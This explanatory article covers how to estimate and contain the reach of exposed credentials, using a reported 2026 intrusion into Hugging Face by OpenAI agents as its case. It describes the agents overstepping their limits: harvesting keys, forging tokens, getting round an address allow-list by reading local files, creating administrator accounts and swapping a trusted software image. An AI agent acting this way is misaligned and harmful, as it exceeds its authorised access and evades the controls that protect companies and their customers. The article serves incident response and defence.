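| Those tokens, and full control of a machine | A stored object containing 136 keys |
| A private-network key from that object | A route to internal build systems and source code |
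| A connector credential from that object | Administrator access to two clusters within one second |
| A signing key from the harvested secrets | New tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted |

Delinea says that ten of the twelve steps it lists were reads and the other two created new tokens, but it labels only four as reads. The other eight include uploading the dataset, running code and logging in with keys that the agents already had. Delinea's broader point still holds, because the agents mostly used credentials as the systems expected and didn't have to defeat a login.

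The object with 136 keys matters most for the calculation. Delinea identifies two of those keys that the agents used to extend the campaign. Investigators could find out what the agents touched by concentrating on the keys the agents used, but Hugging Face had to follow the other 134 as well to find out what the agents could have reached. If Hugging Face had stored each key separately and given each service access only to its own, a single read would have added one credential to the graph instead of 136.

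According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 of the agents' operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. A refusal helps investigators check their graph because it shows that a particular identity lacked a particular edge at that moment, though another identity may have had access.

### Why the estimate is too large or too small

Unused permissions make the blast radius larger than the likely damage. A service account may have permission to read every bucket but only ever open one. The calculation is right to include the other buckets, because an intruder could use permissions that the account's owner never used. But if a company tells all 40 hotels that they were "within the blast radius", many will assume they lost data.

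The calculation can also include edges that don't work. In Unit 42's Vertex AI demonstration, the token's scope included Gmail and Drive but did not by itself give access to them. An analyst who read only the scope would have added both to the radius. Similarly, a graph that shows the password to a database but not the firewall blocking the route would wrongly place the database within the radius.

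A blast radius estimate is too small if the search misses a secret, which happens easily because keys turn up in chat messages, old backups and program output. It is also too small if it relies on permissions that were tightened after the attack. After the July attack, Hugging Face stopped programs in its clusters from requesting the underlying machine's cloud identity. A graph drawn from the repaired settings would leave out that connection, which the agents had used. Investigators need the settings from the time of the attack, so a company should save dated copies of them.

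Software flaws create edges that don't appear in any permission settings. The agents tried to make Hugging Face's dataset worker fetch the machine's cloud credentials, but the worker's list of permitted web addresses blocked them. They then made it read local files, which the list didn't cover, and got the worker's own credentials. Under the permission settings, a stranger who uploaded a dataset had no permission to read those credentials.

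A company can ask what each program would expose if it had an undiscovered flaw. Delinea suggests assuming that any flaw that lets outsiders read files exposes at least all the credentials the affected program holds, so the calculation for a program with six keys would start from those six. It makes sense to begin with programs that open files from strangers, including agents.

### Have researchers tested these graphs on agents?

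Published work on permission graphs for agents mostly consists of definitions and proofs, with little about how accurate the graphs are. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses its graph to decide whether an agent's access is authorised, which assumes the graph is correct.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with agents that delegate work to other agents. It gives each resource r a weight, blast(r), between 0 and 1, for the damage that its misuse could do. Each principal pᵢ in the chain has a budget, and the paper defines its maximal blast radius as

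BRₘₐₓ(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βₘₐₓ(pᵢ) − βconsumed(pᵢ)}

where R(S(pᵢ)) is the set of resources in the principal's scope, βₘₐₓ is its ceiling, and βconsumed is how much of the budget the chain has already used. If an agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and the chain has used 0.2, the agent can touch only resources with a weight of 0.3 or less.

The paper proves that this set cannot grow as one agent delegates to another:

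BRₘₐₓ(pᵢ) ⊆ BRₘₐₓ(pᵢ₋₁)

The proof works because no agent can pass on a wider scope or a higher ceiling than its own, and the amount used never falls. The guarantee is useful when work passes through several agents, but it covers only authority that the system controls. If the last agent finds a cloud key in a file, that key has permissions granted outside the system, so the guarantee holds only if the agent can't use the key without going through the same check.

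The set can also overstate what an agent could do within its budget. If the remaining budget is 0.3 and ten files each weigh 0.1, the set includes all ten, although the agent can open only three. The result's accuracy also depends on the weights, which the company chooses.

Commercial tools draw similar maps. GitGuardian says its product links each credential to the identities and permissions behind it, but gives no error rate. A fair test would plant known keys in a test system, run the tool, and compare its list with the resources those keys can actually reach. If 100 resources were reachable and the tool listed 120, of which 90 were correct, then 75% of its list would be right and it would have found 90% of the reachable resources. The 90% matters more when the list is used as an outer limit on what the keys can reach, because nobody will warn the owners of the ten resources it missed.

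### "No evidence of access"

After an incident, companies often announce that they have "no evidence" of access to customers' data. This can mean that they checked reliable records and found nothing, or that they had no records to check. The booking company could truthfully say this about the ten unlogged buckets, because it had no logs that could show access. For the 28 buckets whose logs show no reads, the company has evidence that nobody accessed the data.

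The difference depends on how likely the investigators were to find a trace if the access had happened. Let p be the chance, before they look, that the agent read a file, and c the chance that their search would reveal such a read. If they find nothing, and a search never produces a false trace, the chance that the agent read the file becomes

p(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 50%. With complete logs and a careful search, c might be 95%, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a read to about 5%. With no logs, c is zero and the chance stays at 50%. A search as weak as the plain search of Hugging Face's logs, with a c of 25%, would lower the chance only to 43%.

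Hugging Face's losses are a good case to examine because the public accounts changed as the evidence did.

| Date in 2026 | Account | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first notice | Access to some internal datasets and credentials, with the check of customers' data unfinished |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | Five customer datasets, records of search queries, one internal database, and an object with 136 keys |
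| 30 July | Hugging Face's correction | The five datasets appeared to be connected to the benchmark, replacing a firmer claim about solutions |
| August | OpenAI's technical report | Four downloaded code repositories, and private data that agents had copied to public places |
| September | An outside researcher's findings | Earlier probing through two users' accounts |

In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and applications, but it had not finished investigating. The notice also made a stronger claim, that the company had verified its software packages as clean. noze explains that the published packages matched their expected digests, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Altering a package would have changed its digest, whatever the access logs contained. The match is therefore evidence that nobody altered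 the packages, as long as the agents could not also alter the list of expected digests.

The claim that the agents changed nothing in the internal database is also fairly strong. According to Delinea, Hugging Face reviewed the database's audit log for the whole intrusion and found no writes from the machines involved. The evidence about what the agents took from the database is weaker, because it comes from network records, which may miss a small transfer.

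A "no evidence" statement can also be incomplete if someone else has better records. Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's July account says the agents' forged tokens "were only observed" reading the agents' own private datasets. But in August, OpenAI described a forged token that the agents used to open a user's private CyberGym file. The two accounts may concern different tokens. If they concern the same ones, Hugging Face either didn't log the download or didn't find it in its logs, though OpenAI could see it from the agents' side.

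OpenAI's report also mentions an agent that read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether that dataset is one of the five Hugging Face counted, so the count is best read as the number Hugging Face had identified by late July.

An investigation of one period can establish little about another. Even a perfect review of the logs from 9 to 13 July, for example, would not have revealed the earlier activity described in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already disclosed that one user's token was used that day to look for a file, but researchers told Reuters that the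 probing seemed to go further. They stressed that they had no evidence of a breach in May.

Reports that repeat a careful statement can leave out its limits. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* gives the earlier wording, that the five datasets held the benchmark's solutions. noze says the attack did not affect customers' or partners' data, although its own summary lists the five datasets, which Hugging Face classes as customer content.

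*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends reporting access, modification and publication in separate sentences. In the July intrusion, for example, no unauthorised package shipped, but the agents could write to private code. A company should also name the records it checked and the period they cover. "The read logs for 28 buckets, complete for 1 to 30 June, show no access by this key" gives a customer much more information than "we have no evidence of access".

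### What replacing a key undoes

After a crossing, the usual first step is to rotate the exposed keys, which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. Revoking a key removes every edge leading out of it in the graph, but only from that moment on.

| What happened before the rotation | Effect of rotating the key | What else the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the key ended up in logs or transcripts | The copies stop working | Check the same files for other keys and for customers' data |
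| The agent copied data | None | Tell the people affected |
| The agent used the key to read other keys | None on the other keys | Rotate those too |
| The agent created accounts or tokens | They often keep working | Delete the accounts and revoke the tokens |
| The agent changed a file or program | None | Compare it with a trusted copy |
| An outsider influenced an agent that has valid access | None, if the agent receives the new key | Narrow the agent's access |

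The July intrusion left OpenAI with a lot to clean up. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six programs that agents had started. Earlier in the month, agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with one of their own. Rotating keys would not have removed that image. OpenAI says it found no evidence that any other workload had run it. The strength of that finding depends on whether the service logged every download and whether agents with administrator rights could have changed the logs.

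If an intruder has stolen a signing key, the company has to replace it and make every service reject tokens signed with the old one, because revoking tokens is not enough. Delinea says companies often put this off because it interrupts many services at once. It recommends keeping the key in a separate service that signs tokens on request, so that no ordinary program can read it. An intruder might still request tokens from that service, but only while they had access to it.

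The order of rotation matters too. If the booking company saves a new database password in a bucket that the old cloud key can still read, an intruder who has that key can read the new password. The company can use the graph to find the keys that lead to other keys, revoke those first, and then replace the ones they exposed.

Rotating a password makes every copy of it in model transcripts useless, including copies in the model provider's records, which is better than trying to find and delete each one. But if a saved transcript contains three keys and the company rotates only the one that raised an alert, anyone who can open the transcript still has two working keys. The transcript may also contain guests' names that the agent looked up with the password, and rotation doesn't protect those.

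An exposed credential can also let in someone other than the agent. SC Media reports that the public repositories the agents used for storage held working credentials. One cloud credential remained valid for roughly three or four hours after the agents uploaded it, and a database credential had no expiry date. Anyone who found the repositories could have copied these credentials. An investigator who searches the logs only for the agents' addresses and patterns of activity might miss someone else who used them.

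Companies often fail to revoke exposed keys. GitGuardian reports that 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Some owners may have judged a key harmless, but many seem never to have acted.

Basing key rotation on what the agents could have reached is safer than basing it on what the logs show they reached. Hugging Face did something similar when it revoked the credentials it knew the agents had taken and then began a wider, precautionary rotation. In the example with 40 buckets, the company should replace the second cloud key even if it was in a bucket that nobody appears to have opened, because replacing it may take an engineer an hour and leaving it in place could expose 20 hotels' documents.
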